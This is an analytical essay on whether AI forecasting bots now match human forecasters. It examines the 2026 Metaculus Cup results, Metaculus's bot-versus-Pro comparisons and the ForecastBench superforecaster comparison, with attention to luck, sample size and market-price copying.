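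The calculation also treats the questions as independent. If the fifty questions were 25 pairs, and the same surprise decided both questions in each pair, the variation over a season would rise from 128 points to about 180. A season with several questions on the same war could easily have some of this correlation. All of these corrections make the lead look less impressive, except the one for time-averaging, which could make it look more or less impressive.

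The table shows how often a bot would finish ahead of one particular human over fifty questions, given its true advantage and the two estimates of variation:

| Bot's true advantage per question | Variation of 18 points | Variation of 32 points |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points (the human is better) | 22% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 65% | 59% |
| 2 points | 78% | 67% |
| 5 points | 97% | 87% |

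A bot that is 2 points worse per question than the human would still finish ahead in between a fifth and a third of Cups. If someone thought before the season that the bot was equally likely to be as good as the human or 2 points better, seeing it finish ahead should raise their confidence that it is better from 50% to only about 60%.

The Cup is better at detecting large differences. A bot that was 5 points better per question would usually lead by about 250 points, and laertes's lead over the best human was much smaller. The result is therefore some evidence against the idea that the best bots are already far ahead of the best people.

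An advantage of 2 points per question would be expected to reach the usual standard for statistical significance after about 320 questions at the lower estimate of variation and nearly 1,000 at the higher one. At three Cups a year, collecting that many questions would take between two and seven years.

Even 297 questions weren't enough to separate the leading bots in Metaculus's spring bot tournament. The top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points, and all ten confidence intervals overlapped.

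### Who the bots beat

Mantic's "600+" human forecasters make the win sound more impressive than it was, because most people who enter a Cup have no chance of winning it. The ranking adds up scores, so someone who answers five questions can't compete with someone who answers fifty. Metaculus has counted the people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions in three earlier seasons, and has also reported where its best template bot finished:

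| Cup | Human entrants | Answered more than 75% of questions | Template bot's rank among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 | 37th |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 | 23rd |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 | 33rd |

In each season, the template bot had the same rank among the frequent forecasters as among all the humans, so every human who beat it was a frequent forecaster. The number of entrants doubled between fall and spring, but the number of serious competitors rose only from 42 to 54. If the summer of 2026 was similar, laertes had about fifty serious human rivals, and beating the other 600 or so proves very little.

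Wilson made a similar point in 2025, when Mantic's bot came eighth. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, a website quoting Time magazine, Wilson warned that the contest had only 60 questions and that most of the roughly 600 contestants were amateurs, some of whom answered only a few questions.

Some of the fifty are very good, and professionals do enter, including the six whom Mantic says its bot beat in the fall of 2025. But the Cup doesn't recruit professionals or pay them for their time. According to the Time report, getting top forecasters to answer a single question can take days and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Cup divides $5,000 among everyone for a whole season, so a professional has little financial reason to enter, or to work on every question after entering. The best human in the Cup is the best of those who chose to spend a summer on it, and there may be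 better forecasters who didn't enter.

### Why more bots mean more bot wins

The number of bots matters too. South Park Commons counted 1,283 entrants in the spring Cup. Subtracting the 1,130 humans leaves about 150 bots, if the two counts are comparable. The bots' own tournament grew from 173 entrants in the spring to 274 in the summer, so the pool of bots that could enter the Cup is growing quickly.

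Suppose ten equally good forecasters have a realistic chance of winning a Cup. A bot will win 10% of the time if one of the ten is a bot, and half the time if five are, as in the top ten on 20 August, even though no bot has become better at forecasting. With five bots, bots would take both of the top two places 22% of the time, and at least three of the top five places half the time. The summer result, with AI systems first, second and fifth, is therefore unremarkable if the best bots and the best people are equally good.

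The winner's score is also likely to exaggerate its skill. The gap between two forecasters typically varies by 128 points, which means each one's own luck varies by about 91. Among ten equally good bots, luck would add an average of about 140 points to the luckiest one's score, if their luck was independent. The same thing happens among the fifty or so serious humans, so the effect favours whichever side has more strong entrants, and absent professionals and additional bots both matter. Metaculus likewise warns that comparing more forecasters in its individual rankings makes it more likely that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

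This example assumes that five bots were good enough to contend. A hundred weak bots would barely raise the chance of a bot win, because even the best of them would be too far behind. In that sense, five bots in the top ten are better evidence of skill than one bot in first place.

But they are not five independent pieces of evidence, because many bots use the same few language models and read the same news. If those models tend to forecast that nothing will happen, a quiet summer will raise all of the bots' scores. Bots could therefore fill the top ten by luck in one season, but this would be less likely to happen repeatedly, with new questions each time.

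### The same names from season to season

If luck alone decided the top ten among about sixty serious contenders, an average of one or two of the spring's top ten would finish there again in the summer. If skill decided everything and nobody's skill changed, all ten would return.

By Alexander's count in July, four of the ten had kept their places: benshindel and MarcosO among the humans, and manticAI and laertes among the bots. With sixty contenders, luck alone would produce four or more repeats only about one time in twenty, and with more contenders it would do so less often. Since six of the ten dropped out, chance or changes in effort must also matter a good deal. The summer season was only about half over, so the July standings were noisier than final ones.

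Two of the three bots in the spring top ten were also in the summer top ten, compared with two of the seven humans. With so few forecasters, the bots' apparent advantage could easily be due to chance.

Mantic's record is stronger evidence because it covers more seasons. If each of sixty contenders had an equal chance every time, a particular one would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of making the top ten in four Cups running. Even if fifty of the contenders were bots, the chance that at least one of them would do it would be only about 4%. So Mantic's bot is almost certainly better than the typical serious entrant in the Cup.

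Some of that consistency could come from diligence, since a bot that answers every question and updates daily has the same advantage every season. But Mantic's bot came fourth of 173 and cassi came sixth in the spring bot tournament, where updating doesn't count, so diligence can't be the only reason they did well in the Cup.

Beating most serious entrants in the Cup, even by enough to place in the top ten, seems to be easier than matching a panel of paid professionals. In the same spring that manticAI made the Cup's top ten, it averaged 12.9 points on the questions it shared with Metaculus's ten professionals, while the lowest-scoring professional averaged 18.6. The upper end of the bot's confidence interval was 21.1, so bad luck may explain part of the gap.

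One good finish doesn't guarantee another. Preseen-Chestnut came third in the spring but was about 40th by July. A forecaster whose spring result was entirely luck would, on average, finish near the middle of the serious field next time, and 40th is close to that. If Preseen-Chestnut were skilled enough to finish third routinely, such a fall would be very surprising.

But luck alone doesn't fit Preseen-Chestnut's other results, because it also came fifth in the spring bot tournament. It is most likely a good bot that had a lucky spring in the Cup and then a poor start to the summer. A technical fault or missed questions could also have contributed. It skipped 69 of the 297 questions in the bot tournament, and doing the same in the Cup would lower its rank by many places.

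### What the next Cups could show

The Fall 2026 Cup opened on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027. Another bot win would by itself be weak evidence that bots forecast better than people. If half the strong contenders are bots and they are no better than the people, bots will win two Cups in a row a quarter of the time. They would win five in a row only about one time in 32, but a growing number of strong bots could explain even that streak.

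A better test would be to choose laertes, manticAI and benshindel now and add up the gaps between their scores over the next several Cups, regardless of who else enters or who wins. If the three are equally good, the lead should switch between them and the average gap per question should shrink towards zero. If the bots are better, their total lead should keep growing at a roughly steady rate.

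## Bots against Metaculus's professional forecasters

Few professionals enter the Cup, but Metaculus also tests bots against them in FutureEval, its series of bot tournaments. In most seasons, ten Pro Forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with the team of Pros. The Pros have scored higher all six times, but in the spring and summer of 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck.

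### How the test works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. These included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Metaculus also gave the Pros about a third of the questions, picked at random, and 99 of these counted towards the comparison.

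The Pros had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, which let them correct one another's mistakes. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, so they always worked from the latest news. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed.

Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their total scores on the 198 questions that the Pros didn't answer. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024), which set out the original method, explains that this avoids multiple comparisons. If Metaculus chose the bots that did best on the questions the Pros also answered, it would count luck on those questions as skill. The spring team included GreeneiBot2, manticAI, laertes and both of Preseen's bots.

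Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one. It takes the median on yes/no questions. On multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales them to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, it averages the curves. If a member misses a question, the team's forecast comes from the others.

### What the scores mean

The two combined forecasts receive a head-to-head score:

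score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pro team's probability for it)

A negative score means the Pros gave the outcome a higher probability than the bots did. Dividing the average score by 100 and undoing the logarithm gives the typical ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A score of −1.25 gives e^(−0.0125), or 0.988, so where the Pros gave the outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 69%. A score of −20 gives a ratio of 0.82, or 57% from the bots against 70% from the Pros. On numeric questions the score compares the heights of two curves, so these percentages are only a guide.

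| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) | 69.8% |

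### From clear defeats to a close result

In 2024 the bots made basic mistakes that the Pros largely avoided. Metaculus asked sets of related questions in which the probabilities of two events should have added up to the probability of a third. Metaculus's *Can AI Outpredict Humans* reports that the Pros' two probabilities added up to 1.02 times the third on average, while the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. The Pros' median forecast also beat all 34 bots that had answered enough questions to compare. In August 2026, de Neufville noted that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities have to add up to 100%.

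The bots' scores then got worse for two quarters, although language models were improving. These early scores are hard to read as a trend because the comparison changed between tournaments. Metaculus reported at the time that the bot "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot. The first two tournaments also had only yes/no questions. In early 2025, as Wilson and Bash describe, Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and bots did badly on these.

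The Pros may also have improved. When Metaculus asked them, they credited learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods more than using AI tools. A template bot running the older model GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 bots to 82nd of 96 within a year. Since that bot stayed much the same, its fall suggests that the other bots were getting better. But the intervals were so wide that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four quarters.

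The score rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026. That is about four times the standard error of the difference, much too large to be luck. Metaculus published no comparison with Pros for the seasons in between, so nobody knows whether the bots caught up gradually or suddenly.

For the summer, Wilson reports a score of −0.26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in about 93.5% of such tests. The spring's p-value of 0.247 was one-sided, counting only gaps in the Pros' favour, and the two-sided equivalent is about 0.49. The change between the two seasons could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

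### Why a close result doesn't prove equality

A test can show no significant difference because there isn't one or because the test has too few questions. A reader commenting on Metaculus's report for late 2024 pointed out that a study with a single question could also show no significant difference, and would reveal very little about the bots or the professionals.

The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. In the spring, that range ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. For the summer, the standard error of about 3.2 points gives an interval extending about 6 points on either side of the score, and the p-value for the change since spring implies nearly the same figure. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its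 interval includes larger gaps in both directions.

If the underlying gap was the same in both seasons, giving more weight to the more precise season gives a combined estimate of −1.0, with an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. Within that interval, where the Pros gave the outcome 70%, the bots would typically have given it between 67% and 71.5%. The interval rules out a large lead for either team but not a small one. Even with variation as low as the spring's, Metaculus would need about 1,250 shared questions to detect a true gap of 1 point, or more than twelve seasons like that one.

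By then the answer would be out of date. If bots improved as fast as language models, at 0.9 points a month, and the Pros didn't improve, even a 4-point lead for the Pros would last less than five months.

In the spring, the Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, which the average doesn't show. If each team were equally likely to win each question, a result this lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. But Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

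This can happen when one side is slightly more confident. Suppose the Pros forecast 80% and the bots 75%. If the event happens, the bots score −6.5, and if it doesn't, they score +22.3. If such events happen 78% of the time, the Pros win on 78% of the questions, yet the bots' average score is only −0.1. So the Pros' more frequent wins don't mean they were more accurate overall. They suggest that the Pros gave the likelier answer a slightly higher probability than the bots did, and lost by more when that answer was wrong.

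### Individual Pros and individual bots

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. The Pros' advantage is clearer there, though it is shrinking:

| Season | Pros who beat every bot | Pros in the top ten | Bots in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 96 |
| Spring 2026 | 9 of 10 | 9 | 173 |
| Summer 2026 | 4 of 10 | 6 | 274 |

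In the spring, the best Pro averaged 25.3 points per question and the highest-ranked bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5. By the summer, four bots placed in the top ten, though Pros still held the first four places. Some of that change could be due to the larger number of bots.

Before the spring result, *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, predicted that bots would soon approach the level of individual Pros, but not the level of the Pro team. Instead, the bot team came close to the Pro team, while nearly every Pro was still ahead of every bot.

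One likely reason is that bots gain more than Pros from having their forecasts combined. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. A median removes one bot's misreading of a question if the other bots read it correctly. The Pros had already seen one another's forecasts, so they had probably corrected many of their mistakes before Metaculus combined their forecasts.

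Missed questions also hurt a bot more in the individual ranking. Preseen-Chestnut's absences lowered its own place but affected the team much less, because nine other bots could fill in.

### Results by type of question

The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions in the spring and worse on the other types:

| Type | Bot team's score, second quarter 2025 | Questions | Bot team's score, spring 2026 | Questions |
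|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | 55 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | 17 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric (continuous scale) | −23.2 | 21 | +3.47 | 21 |

There are two reasons to expect bots to be good at numeric questions. As in Market Pulse, a program can calculate a precise curve instead of drawing one by eye. Metaculus's software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst curves. The website also stops people from submitting such curves.

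But the spring figures are too uncertain to show that bots have an advantage. If scores varied by about 18 points from question to question, as they did across the whole set, the standard error would be about 4 points for 21 questions and 6 for nine. Neither the numeric nor the multiple-choice score is one standard error from zero. A single surprising result could have moved the multiple-choice average by several points. The large improvement since 2025 is more trustworthy than the differences between question types because it appears in all three.

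### Why adding weak bots harms a team

In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well against the Pros, and a team of four scored highest. Scores fell as Metaculus added more bots, then levelled off at around fifty bots. The larger team also did worse in the summer, when the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, about as poor a result as the bot team's in 2024. The team of 274 typically gave the actual outcome a 62% chance where the Pros gave it 70%.

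Combining forecasts cancels mistakes that point in different directions, but it can't cancel a mistake that most of the group shares. For a simple average of n equally good bots, the expected squared error is roughly

b² + s²/n

where b is the error they share and s is the typical size of each bot's own independent error. Suppose ten good bots share an error of 2 percentage points and each has an independent error of 10. The sum is 4 + 100/10, or 14, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 points. If a team of 274 weaker bots shares an error of 6 points, the sum is 36 + 100/274, or 36.4, and the typical error is 6 points. The extra bots have removed almost all the independent error, but that gain is smaller than the harm from the larger shared one.

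On most questions, Metaculus combines forecasts by taking their median, which protects against a few bad forecasts but not against a majority of weak ones. In the summer, the ten best bots made up less than 4% of the full team, so they had little influence on its median.

Large human crowds on Metaculus do much better. The Community Prediction includes many amateurs, yet it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. People probably make more varied mistakes than bots do. More than a third of the bots in the spring tournament were Metaculus's own template bots, which all used the same prompt.

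### Why the Cup came out differently

Bots took the top two places in the Cup the same summer that the Pros took the top four places in FutureEval. The results are compatible because the bots faced different opponents. Anyone can enter the Cup, while FutureEval's ten Pros qualified through strong past records. In the spring, each Pro answered at least 96 of the 99 questions.

The spring results for the Cup's eventual winner, Laertes, show how much this matters. Laertes finished in the top ten of the spring Cup, but in FutureEval's individual ranking that season it was outside the top twenty, behind all ten Pros and at least ten other bots. It may have improved by the summer, but that can't explain the gap between its two spring results.

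The scoring explains some of the difference, because FutureEval, unlike the Cup, doesn't reward constant updating. The two contests also use different sets of questions, and luck matters a good deal in a single Cup.

FutureEval's main result, a near-tie, compares ten professionals working together with ten bots combined. The Cup can't test which team is better because everyone in it, including laertes, competes alone. The near-tie, in turn, doesn't show whether the best bot is better than the best person. FutureEval's individual ranking is the better evidence on that question, and it still had four Pros ahead of every bot in the summer.

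## AI against superforecasters on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, says the comparison shows much less than this.

### Where the questions and the human scores come from

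Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 yes/no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in a template with data from a public source, such as economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia or a database of political violence. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the example of a September 2025 question that asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain swimming world record a month later. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years away.

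The other half are market questions, such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", which the institute takes from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On the tournament leaderboard, entrants may use any tools and also see the original site's crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline. The institute calls this figure the "market forecast", even when the site has no trading.

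The institute waits 50 days before adding a new system to the tournament leaderboard. Until then, the system appears on a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions. A separate baseline leaderboard ranks language models tested without tools or market prices.

All the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 39 superforecasters for *ForecastBench* and gave each of them 20 questions from a set of 200. They had nine days, and about halfway through they could start reading and discussing one another's forecasts and answering extra questions. Each question received about eight forecasts on average, and the median counted as the superforecasters' answer.

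The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the median forecast of a group of ordinary people scored 0.121. The best language model given market prices scored 0.122, and the best without them scored 0.136.

### Comparing forecasts of different events

Today's AI systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, and some questions are much easier than others. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. Murphy gives the formula:

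adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market forecast on the day entries are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the published data, shows how the superforecasters' score is calculated. By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions they had answered had resolved. Their Brier score on those was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Subtracting that margin from the average difficulty of all market questions at the time, 0.0769, gives their adjusted score of 0.0596.

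Dataset questions have no market forecast, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them. Suppose the superforecasters average 0.10 on their questions. An AI model averages 0.15 on the same questions and 0.19 on a newer set, which suggests that the newer set is harder by 0.04. A second AI system, which answered none of the superforecasters' questions, averages 0.14 on the newer set. Subtracting the 0.04 gives it an adjusted score of 0.10, the same as the superforecasters.

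Using a model to link the two question sets works only if it is equally good on both. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, which makes recent questions harder for it and could make newer systems look better than they are. The institute limits the problem by leaving out models whose training data ended more than a year earlier. But the link then has to pass through several models, and each step adds some error.

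### The 0–100 index

In March 2026, the institute began publishing scores on an easier scale:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Its square root is 0.5, so the index is 50. A perfect forecaster scores 100.

Superforecasters scored 70.6 that month. According to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, a forecaster would get the same score by saying 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that didn't. The index is not a percentage of correct answers, since a forecaster who said 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side every time but score only 51.

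The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected a claim by Kučinskas and colleagues that the index, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts. A reader pointed out that this isn't strictly true, because on a single question the index depends on the unsquared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which favours exaggerated forecasts. The institute also explained why the error doesn't affect the ranking.

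### From a clear lead to likely parity

The superforecasters' overall lead nearly disappeared within a year:

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (converted from Brier scores) | 71.5 | 68.2 | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 2.7 |
| About mid-September 2026 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

The September figures come from Harford, who also gives 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

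The superforecasters' score fell even though their forecasts never changed. ForecastBench recalculates the average difficulty in the formula as questions resolve, and when it rises, everyone's index falls. Dominus found that this lowered the superforecasters' index on market questions alone from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable. The gap between two forecasters on the same date is more reliable, though it also shrinks a little as the average difficulty rises.

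In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in AI scores and expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026. By March 2026, the same method gave a date of May 2027, with a 95% range from April 2026 to May 2028. The institute's July announcement came near the start of that range.

Cassi's system was the best AI entry in July. It was slightly behind the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives it a one-sided p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the gap. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These three were about one standard error behind, so the case for parity is weaker for them than for Cassi's system.

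Cassi's system was also the first identified AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this significant because such questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions favour a program that can look up many figures. By 11 August, Cassi's system had a score of 76.6 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

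A one-point lead is too small to show whether Cassi's system or the superforecasters are better. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047. The confidence intervals that Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so two equally good forecasters would finish at least 0.0047 apart about 70% of the time.

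The improvement since spring is clearer. In April, the best AI entry scored 75.8 on market questions, which works out to about 0.002 worse than the market.

On dataset questions, AI entries had matched the superforecasters by May, and in July, 17 of them were above the superforecasters on the preliminary table. The top three came from a company called Torchcast. Rankings on that table can change quickly. Three of the four Google DeepMind models that were above the superforecasters in March had dropped below them by April. The institute says its tests show that early results are fairly stable, but a system can join the table after about ten days, when only its shortest-range forecasts have resolved.

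### The baseline from 2024

Good Judgment published its fullest list of objections, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, in April, and answered the parity announcement in July with *Not So Fast*. It objects most strongly to comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024.

The institute concedes much of this. In its July announcement, it warned that the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time" and promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall of 2026. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander was still citing the July finding on 19 November, after talking to people at the institute.

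The superforecasters' scores date from 2024, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Superforecasters may have improved since then, partly by using language models, and the old scores would then understate how well they forecast now. But the market questions compare each forecaster with the market at the time. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same amount is harder now, and the comparison is unfair to the newer AI systems. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusual mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

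Good Judgment has a stronger point about the dataset questions. The superforecasters had not seen them before when they made their forecasts in 2024. AI developers now know the templates and sources, and can build systems specifically for them. The institute planned to update these questions in the fall too.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers a little evidence on how a current team does. In it, Good Judgment scored its day-before-election forecasts for 16 races. They had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. That lead of 0.015 is close to the 2024 group's lead of 0.0173 over the market, so it gives no sign that the old baseline badly understates superforecasters. But 16 races on one night are a small and closely related sample. The superforecasters were more confident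 than Polymarket in several Democrats who won, and one national shift in votes could have made all of those forecasts look good. The comparison also included no AI system.

### Working alone, without updates

Good Judgment says the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although its research shows that teams do better. It normally assigns at least 16 people to a question, has some of them challenge the group's reasoning, and revises the forecast as news arrives.

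It is fair to say that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" for the first half of the nine days, but Good Judgment's earlier claim that they "did not work in teams" leaves out the group stage that Karger and colleagues describe. Still, eight people who can talk to one another for a few days are a weaker team than Good Judgment would provide.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post objected that the benchmark favours the humans because it compares one language model with the median of a group. That was a reasonable objection when the best entry was GPT-4.5 on its own, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

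It is less clear which side the lack of updating hurts. AI systems also submit only one set of forecasts per round, but they receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, while a superforecaster who answered early and didn't return had older news. A test with regular updates would reward Good Judgment's methods, but it would also favour bots, as the Metaculus Cup does.

### Data-heavy questions

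Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, and the institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on them. That is why it put so much weight on Cassi's market result.

Good Judgment replies that many market questions are effectively dataset questions. It cites two of the institute's examples: whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients are more likely to ask about a new geopolitical crisis for which there is little data.

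About half of the market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them, with the market forecast within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. A high score on these questions is evidence that a system avoids large mistakes, but weaker evidence of good judgment when the outcome is uncertain.

Good Judgment adds that its clients often want a range of possible values instead of a yes/no probability. The institute acknowledged in 2025 that using only yes/no questions limits what the benchmark can measure, and it planned to add questions about ranges in the fall of 2026.

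### Many AI entries

Companies can enter one system after another, so one may eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. Suppose ten systems are each really one standard error worse than the superforecasters. If their luck were independent, there would be an 82% chance that at least one finished ahead. The true chance would be lower, because the systems share much of their luck.

The 50-day wait removes some lucky results, but the institute warned in its announcement that rankings could change as more questions resolved. Luck is a poor explanation for Cassi's place at the top, because an earlier Cassi entry tied for best AI system in March and Cassi's bot did well in Metaculus's spring bot tournament.

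Luck matters more for the claim that Cassi's system can beat the market. Dominus tested 527 entries on market questions and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, no entry, including the superforecasters, did significantly better. When tested alone, Cassi's system beat the market (p = 0.004), and so did the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

Dominus defends testing only these two by saying that other people had already singled them out. That is a good reason for testing the superforecasters, whom the institute included from the start, but a weaker one for testing Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it already led the table.

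### Copying market prices

An AI system can score well on market questions just by repeating the market forecast it is shown. The institute found this problem itself. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention this or examine whether the leading systems do the same. It also points to a test of forecasts of interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market-based estimates and did no better than the market.

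The scoring already limits what copying can achieve, because market questions are scored by how much a forecaster improves on the market. Dominus calculated what different strategies would have scored on 11 August:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without market forecasts | 51.5 |
| The same models, with market forecasts | 68.1 |
| Anyone copying the market forecast they were shown | 70.9 |
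| Anyone copying the market forecast on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50% until they were given a market forecast, and even then they would have scored better by copying it unchanged. For most AI entries, a good score on market questions is therefore poor evidence of independent skill.

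Copying market prices alone can't explain Cassi's score, even if the system looked up current prices just before the deadline. But it may start from those prices and improve on them, and it does review any forecast that differs sharply from the market. The superforecasters saw the market forecast on all 90 of their market questions, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Because both Cassi and the superforecasters could build on market forecasts, the comparison can't show how either would do on a question that no market covers.

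### What the Metaculus tests avoid

Metaculus's comparisons between bots and Pro Forecasters escape several of these objections:

| Objection to ForecastBench | Does it apply to Metaculus's Pro comparisons? |
|---|---|
| The human forecasts are old | No. The Pros make new forecasts in each comparison. |
| People and AI answer different questions | No. Both teams answer the same ones. |
| The people work mostly alone | No. The Pros discuss the questions. |
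| Nobody updates over a longer period | Yes. Metaculus scores only the forecast standing at the close. |
| The questions are data-heavy | Partly. Many ask about figures such as car deliveries. |
| All questions are yes/no | No. Some are numeric or multiple-choice. |
| One of many AI entries may get lucky | No, for the team result. Metaculus picks the bots by their scores on other questions. |
| AI can copy people's forecasts | Partly. Bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, but may find a market on the same event. |

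By Wilson's figures, the Pros' lead over AI in the spring and summer of 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. This no longer fits the record of beating AI "by a large margin" that Good Judgment cited in July, when it praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh.

The two tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. A faulty difficulty adjustment could produce a false tie on ForecastBench, but it couldn't affect Metaculus's comparison. Both tests leave out most of the work Good Judgment does for clients, such as deciding which questions to ask. Good Judgment says language models haven't matched its superforecasters in that work, but it calls the sample small and gives no figures.

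### What superforecasters expected

In February 2026, the institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among AI experts, and 2033 among members of the public.

Good Judgment's account of the survey, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, emphasises the forecasters' reasons. Some expected an early AI win partly because of the benchmark's design, citing the old baseline, the data-heavy questions and the number of AI entries. Another thought the last improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI because it would take excellent calibration and restraint across many odd kinds of question.

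AI now looks likely to overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench well before 2028. In the September figures, the best system was still 0.1 points behind them overall. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

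## Short-range, long-range and conditional questions

A Metaculus Cup season lasts four months, so all of its questions must resolve within that time, and many resolve within weeks. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but Good Judgment pointed out in early 2026 that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-range and rich in data. People who pay for forecasts often want to know about the next decade, or what would happen if they chose one policy over another, and the bots' record is much weaker evidence of how well they can answer those questions.

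### Why short-range skill may not carry over

Fresh news helps most when the deadline is close. A bot that checks the news every day may notice before most people that a vote has been postponed, and the Cup rewards it for changing its forecast at once. Today's news rarely changes the answer to a question about 2040. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which language models' performance fell by 21.5% on true/false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones over four years, as their training data aged. Giving the models articles to read reduced the decline but didn't remove it, and a model forecasting 2040 today can't be given articles from the years in between.

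Expecting nothing to change also works less well over long periods. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, "no" is the right answer 95% of the time for a one-month question but only 54% of the time for a one-year question. Over a decade, the monthly chance itself is likely to shift as laws, technologies and governments change.

Many long-range outcomes also require several steps to succeed. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 60% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A forecaster who estimates 70% for each step gets about 17%, so a 10-point error at each step roughly doubles the final estimate.

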